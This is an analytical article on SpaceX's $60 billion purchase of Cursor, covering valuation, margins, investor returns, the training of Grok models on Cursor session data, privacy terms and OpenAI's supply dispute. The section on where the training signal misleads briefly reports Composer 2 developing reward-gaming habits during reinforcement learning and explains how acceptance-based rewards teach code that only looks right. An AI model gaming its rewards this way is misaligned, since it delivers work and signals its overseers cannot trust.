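
The multiple of 15 makes SpaceX's bargaining look slightly better than it was. The companies fixed the price in April, when it was about 22 times Cursor's revenue, and the multiple fell because that revenue grew over the next two months.

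SpaceX's $60 billion price was about 15% above what Cursor would have been worth after the abandoned April round. Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) reported that the valuation did not include the new investment, so the $2 billion would have brought Cursor's value to at least $52 billion. The premium is usually given as 20% because the price is compared with $50 billion, which leaves out the investment. The price was 105% above Cursor's valuation in its last completed round, in November.

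### Which revenue figure to use

Accounts of the purchase put Cursor's annualized revenue anywhere from $1 billion to $4 billion, mostly because they used figures from different dates. CNBC's report on the June announcement, quoted in Daring Fireball's *SpaceX, Newly Public, to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026), still used the $1 billion that Cursor had announced in November. In April, Granda used the February figure of $2 billion to calculate a price of 30 times annualized revenue. The Information reported that annualized revenue had reached $2.7 billion in March.

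Two estimates of Cursor's revenue in May differ by $1 billion. A report on May 21 gave $3 billion, while Sacra estimated $4 billion for the same month. A Forbes source put revenue above $4 billion shortly before the June deal, according to Oninvest. Cursor may have added $1 billion in a few weeks, since it had added about $700 million between February and March. The $3 billion figure could also have been slightly out of date when it was published. None of these figures comes from audited accounts.

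The $2.6 billion figure covers only business customers. TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* labeled it business-to-business revenue, and Digital Applied (2026) described it as part of the $4 billion total. That would make it 65% of Cursor's sales, close to the 60% that Sacra attributed to large corporate buyers.

SpaceX therefore paid about 23 times Cursor's revenue from business customers, 20 times the May figure for all customers, or 15 times the June estimate. The first multiple excludes individual developers' subscriptions, which SpaceX also bought, so a range of 15 to 20 is a fairer measure of the price.

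All of these multiples would be higher if calculated from a full year's sales. Estimating Cursor's monthly revenue by drawing straight lines between the reported figures gives a total of roughly $1.5 billion for the 12 months to May 2026. On that basis, SpaceX paid about 40 times revenue.

### Multiples at other companies

Investors were paying a higher multiple of revenue for the leading AI labs than Cursor's 22 in April. Anthropic raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, or 27 times its annualized revenue of $14 billion. OpenAI's round at the end of March valued it at $852 billion, or about 35 times its annualized revenue, based on roughly $2 billion a month.

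PitchBook (2026) calculated that, at the offer price of its shares, SpaceX was worth 47.8 times its forecast revenue for 2026. SpaceX therefore paid less for each dollar of Cursor's sales than investors had just paid for each dollar of SpaceX's, even though the SpaceX multiple used forecast revenue.

Large software companies were much cheaper relative to their sales. When SpaceX passed Microsoft in market value on June 16, both were worth less than $3 trillion. Microsoft's value was therefore less than 11 times its sales of about $282 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025. Microsoft was growing far more slowly than Cursor, but it was very profitable.

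### Margins and the cost of models

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Cursor's was negative, and its largest direct cost was the use of other companies' models. Software companies routinely have gross margins of 70% to 80%, according to *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025).

Dotan's sources blamed a group of individual developers who used far more computing than their subscriptions covered. A developer on a flat monthly plan could run an agent all day, and Cursor would owe Anthropic for every step. Business contracts had much better margins because they combined a per-user fee with usage charges.

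The Information reported a gross margin of −23% for the quarter that ended in January 2026, meaning Cursor spent $123 on direct costs for every $100 of sales. Judging by its annualized revenue, Cursor probably took in a little over $300 million that quarter, which would put its direct costs near $400 million. Cursor has not disclosed how much of this went to Anthropic, OpenAI or any other supplier.

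By April the margin was slightly positive. The Next Web (2026) attributed this to Cursor's own Composer model and its use of cheaper outside models. The move toward business customers probably also helped. Sacra's analysis of the purchase still gave a margin of about −20% in June, but its company profile of Cursor showed a slightly positive margin by April, so the lower figure most likely dates from the winter.

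Some startups, including Cursor according to The Information, book part of their spending on models as marketing, which raises the gross margin without reducing the loss. A small positive margin calculated this way could be negative under stricter accounting.

Yet Cursor had raised $3.38 billion and still had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year. Its losses and acquisitions since 2022 had therefore used about $700 million, plus any cash that customers had paid in advance.

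How expensive the deal looks depends heavily on Cursor's gross margin. At a normal software margin of 75%, revenue of $4 billion would leave $3 billion in gross profit, and SpaceX would have paid 20 times that. At a margin of 5%, gross profit would be $200 million and the multiple would be 300. A buyer paying $60 billion had to believe that Cursor would eventually keep most of the money it was then paying to model suppliers.

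### The deal among the largest technology acquisitions

The published values of large acquisitions are not directly comparable because some include the debt that the buyer takes on, some subtract the target's cash, and others count only the shares. The table divides the best-known figure for each deal by the target's revenue in its last full year before the announcement. For Cursor, it uses the 12-month revenue estimate above.

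| Buyer and target | Announced | Value | What the value covers | Multiple of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, xAI | 2026 | $250 billion | Shares, without debt | 78 |
| Broadcom, VMware | 2022 | $69 billion | $61 billion for the shares plus $8 billion of net debt | 5 |
| Microsoft, Activision Blizzard | 2022 | $68.7 billion | Shares, less Activision's net cash | 8 |
| Dell, EMC | 2015 | $67 billion | Shares, paid for in cash and a new class of stock | 3 |
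| SpaceX, Cursor | 2026 | $60 billion | Shares and employee awards, without debt | about 40 |
| Elon Musk, Twitter | 2022 | $44 billion | Shares, without debt | 9 |

Cursor ranks fifth of the six. Subtracting its cash, as Microsoft did with Activision's, would reduce the value to about $57 billion but leave the order unchanged. Using the deals' values at completion changes the order slightly. The EMC deal was worth about $60 billion when it closed, level with Cursor, because the stock Dell issued traded below its announced value. The VMware deal grew to about $84 billion because Broadcom had promised a fixed number of shares for part of the price, and its share price rose.

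Cursor had much less revenue than most of the others. EMC had sales of about $24 billion in the year before Dell's offer. Cursor was four years old and had probably sold about $1.5 billion of software in 12 months.

Only xAI had a higher multiple, and its price is the least reliable in the table because Musk controlled both companies. Granda estimated that xAI had nearly $30 billion of debt, which would raise the total to about $280 billion.

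### Was it the largest purchase of a startup?

SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion four months before the Cursor deal. xAI was also a young private company backed by venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, so the Cursor deal was not literally the largest acquisition ever of a venture-backed startup. *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that some people thought it might be, and Digital Applied repeated the claim with less hesitation four days later.

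The claim holds if it excludes deals between companies with the same controlling owner and covers only startups that were still private when they sold. The second condition rules out Twitter, which had venture investors in its early years but had been listed for almost nine years when Musk bought it. Under these conditions, the previous record appears to be Google's purchase of the security company Wiz, agreed at $32 billion in 2025. Cursor's price was nearly twice that.

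### The case that the price was fair

The most direct evidence about the price is that other investors were discussing an investment in April that would have valued Cursor at $52 billion or more. Buyers normally pay extra for control of a company. Even Granda, who disliked the deal, called a multiple of 30 "rich but not irrational" for a developer tool with real momentum among businesses. His multiple would have been 22 if he had used the March revenue figure.

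Andreessen Horowitz, which was due to co-lead the round, already owned part of Cursor, and so did Thrive Capital and Nvidia, the other investors that Bloomberg named. This weakens the evidence, because a higher valuation would have raised the value of their existing stakes, although they were also risking new money.

The second argument for the price is Cursor's growth. Lazarus reported that Cursor's business with large companies had tripled in the first quarter, and The AI Corner reported that the company forecast $6 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. If Cursor reached that, SpaceX would have paid ten times revenue, close to the multiple of an established software company.

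Jan-Erik Asplund of Sacra added that Cursor was worth more inside SpaceX than alone, because a large owner could supply its computing and keep financing it while its margins were thin. He compared this with SpaceX's rockets, which became cheaper after the company began building its own parts. The comparison is imperfect because a rocket engine made in-house only has to work as well as the one it replaces, while developers can compare Cursor's model with Anthropic's every day and choose the better one.

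Margin Points' *Cursor is a great restaurant* argued that the deal had paid for itself before it closed. Cursor had added $1 billion in annualized revenue since April, and SpaceX was trading at more than 100 times revenue, so the new revenue would add $100 billion to SpaceX's value. This assumes that investors would value Cursor's revenue as highly as SpaceX's existing revenue. But in April investors had valued Cursor at about 19 times its revenue, and at that multiple the extra $1 billion was worth $19 billion.

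By June, Granda viewed the deal more favorably. He told Lazarus that paying in highly valued stock was an easy way to keep Cursor from a rival, almost regardless of whether its Composer model ever competed with the best. That supports using the stock to buy Cursor, but the same argument would have applied at $80 billion, so it does little to show that $60 billion was the right price.

### The case that it was too high

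Granda made the fullest criticism in an April note. He valued SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses at about $1.5 trillion and thought its AI division was absorbing enormous sums with "no clear path to competitive parity". He saw Cursor as another such commitment, and asked whether the money would be better spent on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or on Starlink, which already had growing sales and clearer profits.

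The payment in shares weakens the last point, though existing shareholders still gave up part of the rocket and satellite businesses to get Cursor.

He also objected that SpaceX might damage Cursor. If it pushed developers toward Grok instead of letting them choose their models, they might leave, and the revenue Cursor had gained within a year could disappear just as quickly. Lazarus recalled that in the spring many people in Silicon Valley had thought Cursor was already losing ground to Claude Code and Codex.

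Cursor's thin margin may be the strongest reason to doubt the price. A mature company that trades at 25 times its annual profit needs a profit of $2.4 billion to be worth $60 billion. If Cursor eventually kept 20% of its revenue as profit, it would need $12 billion a year in sales, three times its June rate. If it kept 10%, it would need $24 billion. A buyer who expected to wait five years for that profit would want a larger one to offset the delay and risk. Cursor had grown fast enough to make $12 billion in sales plausible, but to keep even 10% as profit, it would have to pay suppliers a much smaller share of its revenue than it had that winter.

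Daring Fireball, a technology blog, criticized the price on different grounds, calling SpaceX's valuation "insane" and its shares "funny-money stock". But overvalued shares would make Cursor cheaper for SpaceX, so the valuation should have worried Cursor's shareholders, who were accepting the stock as payment.

On the evidence available in June, $60 billion was a normal price for an AI company in 2026, though extremely high compared with earlier software deals. Cursor's revenue was enough to support the price by the standards of other AI companies, but its profits did not yet support it by either standard.

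### Who gained

Preferred shares made up about 48% of Anysphere's issued stock in April. At the agreed price, they were worth nearly $25 billion, about seven times the total investors had put in.

The earliest backers gained by far the most. The $60 million invested in mid-2024 bought about 15% of the company. Later rounds reduced that stake to roughly 12%, worth about $7 billion before allowing for new employee awards. The $900 million invested in June 2025 became about $5 billion on the same basis. Investors in the November 2025 round roughly doubled their $2.3 billion in nine months. These are estimates for whole rounds, and any investor who sold early received less.

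Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Accel were among Cursor's main backers, according to Lazarus, and Oninvest also listed Google, Nvidia and Yuri Milner's DST Global. Their individual stakes are not public.

Neither is that of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which led the seed round. But the seed investors presumably paid less per share than those who invested at the $400 million valuation, whose money had grown about a hundredfold. If the seed investors kept their shares, their $8 million had become at least $800 million, and the fund, as the lead investor, probably held a large part of it. The sale also made the fund a shareholder in Musk's SpaceX. OpenAI manages the fund, but the money came from Microsoft and other partners, so much of the profit would go to them.

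Quartz (2026) reported that Forbes expected each of the four founders to be worth $2.7 billion at closing, more than double the previous figure. Each founder's $2.7 billion equals 4.5% of the purchase price. The four include Lunnemark, who had already left the company.

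## Training models on Cursor's data and SpaceX's computers

SpaceX and Cursor began training models together before the acquisition and released the first one, Grok 4.5, five weeks before the deal closed. SpaceX supplied the computers, and Cursor supplied researchers, its agent harness and a large collection of records of developers working with an AI tool. The models improved quickly, but the published tests don't separate the effect of Cursor's data from that of larger models and longer training. Some of the data came from customers, and Cursor had promised not to use their code for third-party training.

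### How a coding session becomes training data

SpaceX expected Cursor's data to improve Grok because the data can show how developers write code. Language models already learn from the enormous amount of finished code on the internet, but that code seldom shows the steps its author took. The record of a Cursor session can include the developer's request, the surrounding code, the model's edit, whether the developer kept the edit, and whether the tests passed.

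Suppose the agent edits three files for the developer who wanted discount codes to expire at midnight in the customer's time zone. The developer accepts two of the edits but corrects the third, because the agent worked out the time zone from the billing address although the shop already stored it in the account settings. The tests then pass.

Engineers can turn this record into training text by putting the request, the relevant files, the agent's searches and commands, their results and the corrected code in order. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. From this text it would learn where a capable agent looks and what the developer wanted in the end. The correction is especially useful because it shows both a mistake and how to fix it.

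Engineers can also use the same record for reinforcement learning. They restore the shop's code to its state before the edit, hide the final tests and give the model the same request eight times. Suppose three attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.375, so each passing attempt is 0.625 above the average and each failing one is 0.375 below it. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. Any code that passes the tests earns the reward, even if it differs from the developer's solution.

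Many training methods also divide these differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the company left out this step for Composer 2, the coding model it released in March 2026. If seven of eight attempts pass and one fails, the failed attempt counts as −2.65 after the division. If all eight pass but one scores 0.99 instead of 1 because of an untidy comment, that attempt also counts as −2.65, so the model would learn as much from an untidy comment as from a broken program.

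### Where the signal misleads

Code that a developer accepts can still be wrong. Suppose the agent had stored each customer's time zone as a fixed number of hours from Greenwich time. In July the tests pass and the developer accepts the edit. After the clocks go back in November, discount codes in New York expire an hour early, at 11 p.m. The edit is still recorded as accepted, so a model trained on that record learns the mistake.

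Developers also sometimes reject correct code, for example because they have changed their mind about the feature. A developer in a hurry judges code mostly by its appearance, so a model rewarded only for acceptance would learn to write code that looks right, whether or not it is. Tests are harder to pass with incorrect code, but they cover only the cases someone thought of.

Composer 2 developed problems of this kind during reinforcement learning. It sometimes began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards for coding style and communication, along with penalties for behavior such as leaving its to-do lists unfinished.

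It also penalized effort, using the formula ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q)). Here x combines the length of the model's work with the number of tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, but raising it from 99 to 104 adds about 0.5. The penalty therefore strongly encouraged quick work on easy requests but gave little incentive to cut corners on long ones.

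### Composer and its Chinese base

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and train them further, which saves a company the cost of training a model from scratch. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so it costs much less to run than if it used them all.

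Cursor chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge, how well they tracked a program's changing state, and how well they predicted the code in Cursor's codebase. Cursor also considered how efficiently each would run.

Training had two phases. In the first, Cursor trained Kimi further on text that was mostly code. To test whether this phase helped, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, different amounts of extra training, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code then earned higher rewards.

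The second phase was reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, with tools and instructions close to those in a customer's copy of Cursor. On long tasks, the model summarized its work so far and continued from the summary. The final reward applied to the summaries too, so the model learned to include the details it would need later.

Cursor measured the result mainly on CursorBench, an internal test built from its own engineers' sessions. In one task, the model gets a short complaint that a program reports failure after three attempts, even though the second and third succeeded. The model has to compare the code with the program's logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a tool that converts the code before it runs. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely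 used public tests, and its description is much shorter.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, against 36.0% for the unmodified Kimi K2.5. Part of the gain from training probably came from practice with Cursor's tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's own run. Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi with its own setup, only 0.7 points below Composer 2.

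Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Within a week, users on X worked out that the model was built on it. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, then called the omission "a miss", and Cursor named Kimi as the base model in its technical report. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the model was part of an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which runs models for others and had helped train Composer 2.

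Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, answered the criticism by saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot. But those shares don't measure how much each company contributed to the model's ability. Composer 1, Cursor's first model, had scored 38.0% on CursorBench, and Kimi, the base model, scored almost as high before Cursor trained it further. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing just to generate attempts, and it depends on a base that can already solve some of the tasks.

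The issue came up again after SpaceX bought the company. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

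Running a downloaded model does not in itself send a customer's code to China. The original training could still have left unwanted behavior in the model that Cursor's additional training didn't remove, and this is harder to rule out. A ban on federal contract work could matter more to SpaceX, a major government contractor, than it would have to an independent Cursor.

Composer 2.5, the next version, used the same base. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the model's additional training data as undisclosed. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Cursor said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. The Grok models therefore gave Cursor an alternative to a Chinese base but did not immediately replace it.

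### The training partnership in practice

Under the April agreement, Cursor contributed data that included prompts and code from its product. Cursor then announced that it would train a much larger model from scratch on Colossus with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much computing as before, according to PulseAugur's *Cursor and SpaceXAI train new AI model with 10x compute*. Training from scratch would end Cursor's reliance on Moonshot's base model, but few startups could have afforded it alone.

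Within about five weeks, SpaceX had trained one of its models on Cursor's data. In late May, Musk announced that V9-Medium, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training. "A lot of Cursor data was added in supplementary training", he wrote in the post, which Backlist reproduced, and he promised more. Developers do supplementary training after a model has learned from general text, adding material on the skills they most want to improve. AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium* reported that the model was three times as large as the one then running Grok.

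V9-Medium almost certainly became Grok 4.5, since SpaceX later described Grok 4.5 and its successor as part of a 1.5-trillion-parameter family. The timing matters for customers because SpaceX was training on Cursor's data before it agreed to the merger on June 16, while the two were still separate companies.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 on July 8 and described it more as a tool for coding and other agent work than as a consumer chatbot. SpaceX trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*.

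The training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. The data covered existing software and exchanges between developers and agents. The amount is plausible. AIxploria put Cursor's active developers at more than 4 million, so one trillion tokens would average at most 250,000 per developer. An agent can produce tens of thousands of tokens on a single difficult task, so even a minority of users could generate trillions within months.

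These records were probably most useful as training text. For reinforcement learning, Cursor described a different method, in which engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the practice environment. Many of the problems had to be too hard for the best existing models, because a model learns nothing new from a task it always solves. Customers' everyday requests would often be too easy.

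Cursor also accidentally included an earlier copy of its own codebase in the training data for Grok 4.5. CursorBench tasks come from work by Cursor's engineers, so the model may have been trained on some of the code it would have to write in the test. Cursor disclosed this, left CursorBench out of its launch results and said it had removed the code from the data for future models. Four months earlier, its researchers had written that drawing tasks from internal sessions completely avoided this kind of contamination.

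### Grok 4.6 and later models

The two companies released Grok 4.6 on August 12, two days before the purchase closed. It came from the same model family as Grok 4.5 but had longer supplementary training. Cursor said the developers used Grok 4.5 to generate examples of completed tasks for training the new model, and other models automatically filtered out the faulty ones. In its statement on the closing, Cursor called Grok 4.6 "an early look" at what the companies could build together.

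Grok 4.7 followed on September 21, with a new, larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) described a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours. Cursor said it had trained the model jointly with SpaceX's AI division. Of the three models, this one best fits the plan for a much larger joint model, though Cursor didn't say it was the planned model.

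The table uses DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software tasks, because all three models have scores at the same effort setting. The company Datacurve ran the test on Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and SpaceX gave the score for Grok 4.7.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Main change | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | 1.5-trillion-parameter base, with Cursor data added | 54.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | Same family, longer supplementary training | 65.9% |
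| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | Larger base, longer reinforcement learning | 71.0% |

Small differences between such scores mean little, since SpaceX's reported scores for the same model have varied by up to one point. It reported 53.0% for Grok 4.5 in July and 54.0% in August, and 65.9% for Grok 4.6 in August and 65.2% in September. A gain of 17 points in less than three months is much larger than this variation.

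All three models started at the same price, $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Composer 2.5 cost $0.50 and $2.50. Cursor had promised more capable models at lower cost. So far, the models have become more capable, but the price per token has stayed the same.

In early December, SpaceX was still testing versions of Grok 4.8 and had not released Grok 5, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk said in August that SpaceX planned to train Grok 5 on all the data it had produced in 25 years. That would apply the reasoning behind the Cursor partnership to rocket engineering as well as software, since private records of past work are hard for competitors to copy in both fields.

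### What Cursor's data improved

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), a document describing the model and its test results, says that "anonymized Cursor workflow data" was used to improve coding and agent performance. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says the same.

Training two copies of a model, one with the Cursor data and one without, would be the clearest way to measure the data's effect. The coding results in the two cards instead compare finished models that differ in several other ways. Grok 4.5 had a much larger base than the previous Grok. Grok 4.6 had longer supplementary training, a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and new reinforcement learning tasks.

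CursorBench resembles the work in the records, but it is an imperfect measure of the effect because Grok 4.5 had trained on Cursor's codebase, which gave it an advantage. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on version 3.2, compared with 66.7% for Grok 4.5 at the same effort setting. If Grok 4.6 did not have the same advantage, the real improvement was larger than 3.2 percentage points. If it inherited the advantage by building on Grok 4.5, the two scores can be fairly compared with each other, but both are inflated relative to those of other companies' models.

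Later scores don't settle this, because Cursor keeps making the test harder. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on version 3.2 and 40.4% on version 4.0. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on version 4.0, though at a higher effort setting.

Composer 2 is indirect evidence that this type of training works. Cursor raised a fixed base model's score on Cursor's own test by 25 points by training it further on code and having it practice in its product. But even this comparison combines the effects of the additional code, reinforcement learning and realistic tools, so it doesn't isolate the value of customers' sessions. Cursor's data probably helped Grok, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

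Some of the records also contain answers from OpenAI's models, which raises a separate question about using those answers to train a competing model. IDC (2026) noted that Cursor had not been accused of misusing OpenAI's models.

### Whose code could enter the training data

Cursor did not say in its Grok 4.5 announcement which customers' sessions it had used, but its privacy terms narrow the possibilities. The main control is Privacy Mode. When it is on, customer data "will not be used for training by Cursor", according to the June 9 version of the company's Data Use page. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, saved a copy of that version.

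Even with Privacy Mode on, Cursor has to send the relevant files from the developer's computer to a model to get an answer. But in a description it supplied for Slack's app directory before the deal, Cursor said that with the setting on, neither it nor other companies would retain the data or train on it.

With Privacy Mode off, Cursor could store some code and usage data to improve its product. According to ConductAtlas, the October 1 version of Cursor's privacy policy ruled out using inputs to train models. A separate ConductAtlas entry showed an exception for users who had "explicitly agreed" to that use. Cursor revised the policy again later that month.

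The customer records in Grok therefore most likely came from people who had Privacy Mode off and had agreed to share their data. This is still a problem for employers, because an employee who uses a personal account for work can agree to share code that belongs to the company.

SpaceX said the data was anonymized but did not describe how in its account of the training. Removing names and email addresses is fairly simple. Code is harder to anonymize because a company's name can appear in thousands of files, and an unusual pricing formula can identify its owner without any name. Developers also sometimes leave passwords in their code. Models occasionally reproduce rare passages from their training data, so any secrets left in the data could reach another user.

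The Slack description is a more serious problem, because in it Cursor said that even with Privacy Mode off, it would store data "never for third-party training". SpaceX was a third party in May, when Musk said its model had been trained on a lot of Cursor data. Cursor may have counted joint training as its own, or got new consent from those users. It could also have supplied only data that didn't come from customers, but that is hard to reconcile with its statement that the data captured "a wide-range of user interactions". Without an explanation from Cursor, it is unclear whether it kept its promise.

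### How the terms changed with the owner

Cursor changed its terms several times during the deal. On June 10, six days before SpaceX exercised its option, Cursor revised its description of how Privacy Mode handles data, according to ConductAtlas. On July 15, a week after Grok 4.5 came out, it published a new version of its Data Use page with four fewer sentences and ten altered ones. The new version also added SpaceX's AI division to the model providers whose documentation users should review.

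The clearest change linked to the new owner came on August 14, the day the purchase closed. According to ConductAtlas, Cursor's new terms of service replaced arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles disputes, with lawsuits under the law of Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated. This changed how customers could pursue a complaint, but did not itself give SpaceX more rights to their code.

On August 29 Cursor removed two sentences about codebase embeddings from the Data Use page, according to ConductAtlas. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of pieces of code, which Cursor's search uses to find relevant passages. The removal left customers with less information about this data, but it isn't evidence that Cursor had begun to train on the embeddings. It may have reflected a change in how the search worked.

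The relevant terms for the data in the first two joint models are those that applied while Cursor was still independent. The August changes could not have covered that data, because SpaceX released both models before the purchase closed, and the newest data in Grok 4.6's supplementary training dated from June.

### Customers' objections

Some customers objected as soon as SpaceX announced the purchase. In *Warning*, Penn (2026) compared the terms for Cursor and Grok and judged that Cursor's gave significantly stronger privacy protection to customers without an enterprise contract. Penn, who is not a lawyer, advised those who used private data with Cursor to find another product and request deletion of their data before the deal closed.

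Customers had reason to worry, because a new owner can change the terms for future use. The merger left Anysphere's existing contracts in place, including its promises to customers. But a promise not to share data with third parties protects customers less once SpaceX owns Anysphere, because companies' terms often treat a parent differently from an outsider.

Cursor does not appear to have answered Penn directly. It generally responds to such concerns by pointing to Privacy Mode, while SpaceX says it anonymizes the data. A customer who turned on Privacy Mode could keep later sessions out of training, if Cursor followed its terms. Deleting old data in June would have done less, because SpaceX had already trained on Cursor's records by late May, and deleting a stored session doesn't remove what a model has learned from it.

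## Access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under the new owner

Two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor. It let its proposed deadline of November 12, 2026, pass without cutting off access, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Anthropic also competes with Cursor, but it responded to OpenAI's notice by promising Cursor more capacity.

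### How a coding tool resells models

Cursor buys access to models from makers such as OpenAI and sells it to developers. Under a supply contract, the maker runs the model, and Cursor sends it the developers' requests. The maker charges by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. Developers pay Cursor a subscription that covers a certain amount of use, and pay extra beyond that.

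Most of an agent's bill can come from input, because the harness resends the earlier conversation at every step. Suppose the agent needs ten exchanges to fix the shop's discount codes, and each time the model takes in 40,000 tokens and produces 1,000. At Grok 4.5's launch prices of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the input costs 80 cents and the output 6 cents. Suppliers usually charge less for text the model has just processed, so the real bill would be lower.

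Developers pick a model from a menu or select Auto to let Cursor choose. Cursor offered Grok 4.5 on every plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

OpenAI said in August that it typically writes custom contracts for large partners, partly to make sure they follow its terms of service. Those terms restrict what a customer may do with the models' answers, and the dispute centered on this restriction.

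### What a customer's own key can replace

Developers can also buy access directly from OpenAI. OpenAI gives them an API key, a secret code that identifies their account when a program sends requests to OpenAI's models. They enter the key in Cursor's settings, keep working in Cursor and pay OpenAI for the tokens.

This would have preserved only part of the service after a cutoff. On its help page about the transition, OpenAI listed the features that would and would not accept a customer's key:

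| Cursor feature | What it does | Works with the customer's OpenAI key |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and Agent in the desktop app | Answers questions and carries out tasks on the developer's computer | Yes |
| Tab | Completes code as the developer types | No |
| Auto | Chooses a model for each request | No |
| Cloud agents and Automations | Carry out tasks away from the developer's computer or start them automatically | No |
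| Command line, API and SDK | Let developers run Cursor's agent outside the app | No |

A feature marked "no" in the table could still have worked. Code completion, for example, would have continued with a model that Cursor supplied. But a team that ran OpenAI's models in cloud agents would have had to choose another company's model for that work.

There were two other ways to keep using OpenAI's models. A developer could install OpenAI's Codex as an extension inside Cursor and pay for it through a ChatGPT subscription. Companies that already bought OpenAI's models through Amazon or Microsoft could connect those accounts to Cursor, with the same limits that applied to a key.

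Each route would have been less convenient than the menu. A ChatGPT subscription doesn't cover use through an API key, so developers who chose the key would have paid for that use on top of their Cursor subscription. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* suggested that the easiest option might be to do nothing and use another company's model.

Customers had little legal protection. The Next Web pointed out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) advised developers to keep their instructions, tests and project rules in ordinary files next to their code, where any coding tool could use them.

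### OpenAI's notice of August 28

OpenAI told SpaceX on August 28 that it intended to wind down the contract, and proposed November 12 as the last day of access. It wrote that this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already had, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, including the upcoming Astra.

A change-of-control clause in the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after another company bought Cursor. Anysphere's contracts, including this right to cancel, remained in force after the merger. OpenAI has not published the contract, but November 12 was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the cancellation period may have started on the closing date.

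OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, based on two earlier incidents at companies Musk controlled. In the first, according to OpenAI, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. In *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*, Hart (2026) identified the contract as a data license that had ended early.

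The second was at xAI. OpenAI wrote that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service by distilling OpenAI's models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. For example, a company can give a strong model a million coding problems and train its own model to produce similar answers. The company's model gains some of the strong model's ability, and the company doesn't need access to the strong model's parameters or original training data. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms were similar to the ones xAI had broken.

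The xAI incident is the stronger argument because the business that now trains Grok engaged in the conduct that OpenAI feared. The Twitter incident is less relevant because, under a data license, Twitter would have been the supplier and OpenAI the customer. That dispute may suggest that Musk's companies drop contracts they dislike, but not that they misuse a supplier's models.

SpaceX's ownership of both Cursor and Grok gave OpenAI a more direct reason for concern. In IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), analyst Arnal Dayaratna noted that Cursor could generate a large, concentrated stream of answers from OpenAI's models on writing, debugging and reviewing code. SpaceX had already trained Grok on records of Cursor sessions, so it had a use for these answers, which OpenAI wanted to protect.

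Dayaratna argued that OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave. In his view, the withdrawal would strengthen Codex because developers who wanted OpenAI's best models in a good harness would have one fewer place to get them. He thought OpenAI was willing to give up its revenue from Cursor for that advantage.

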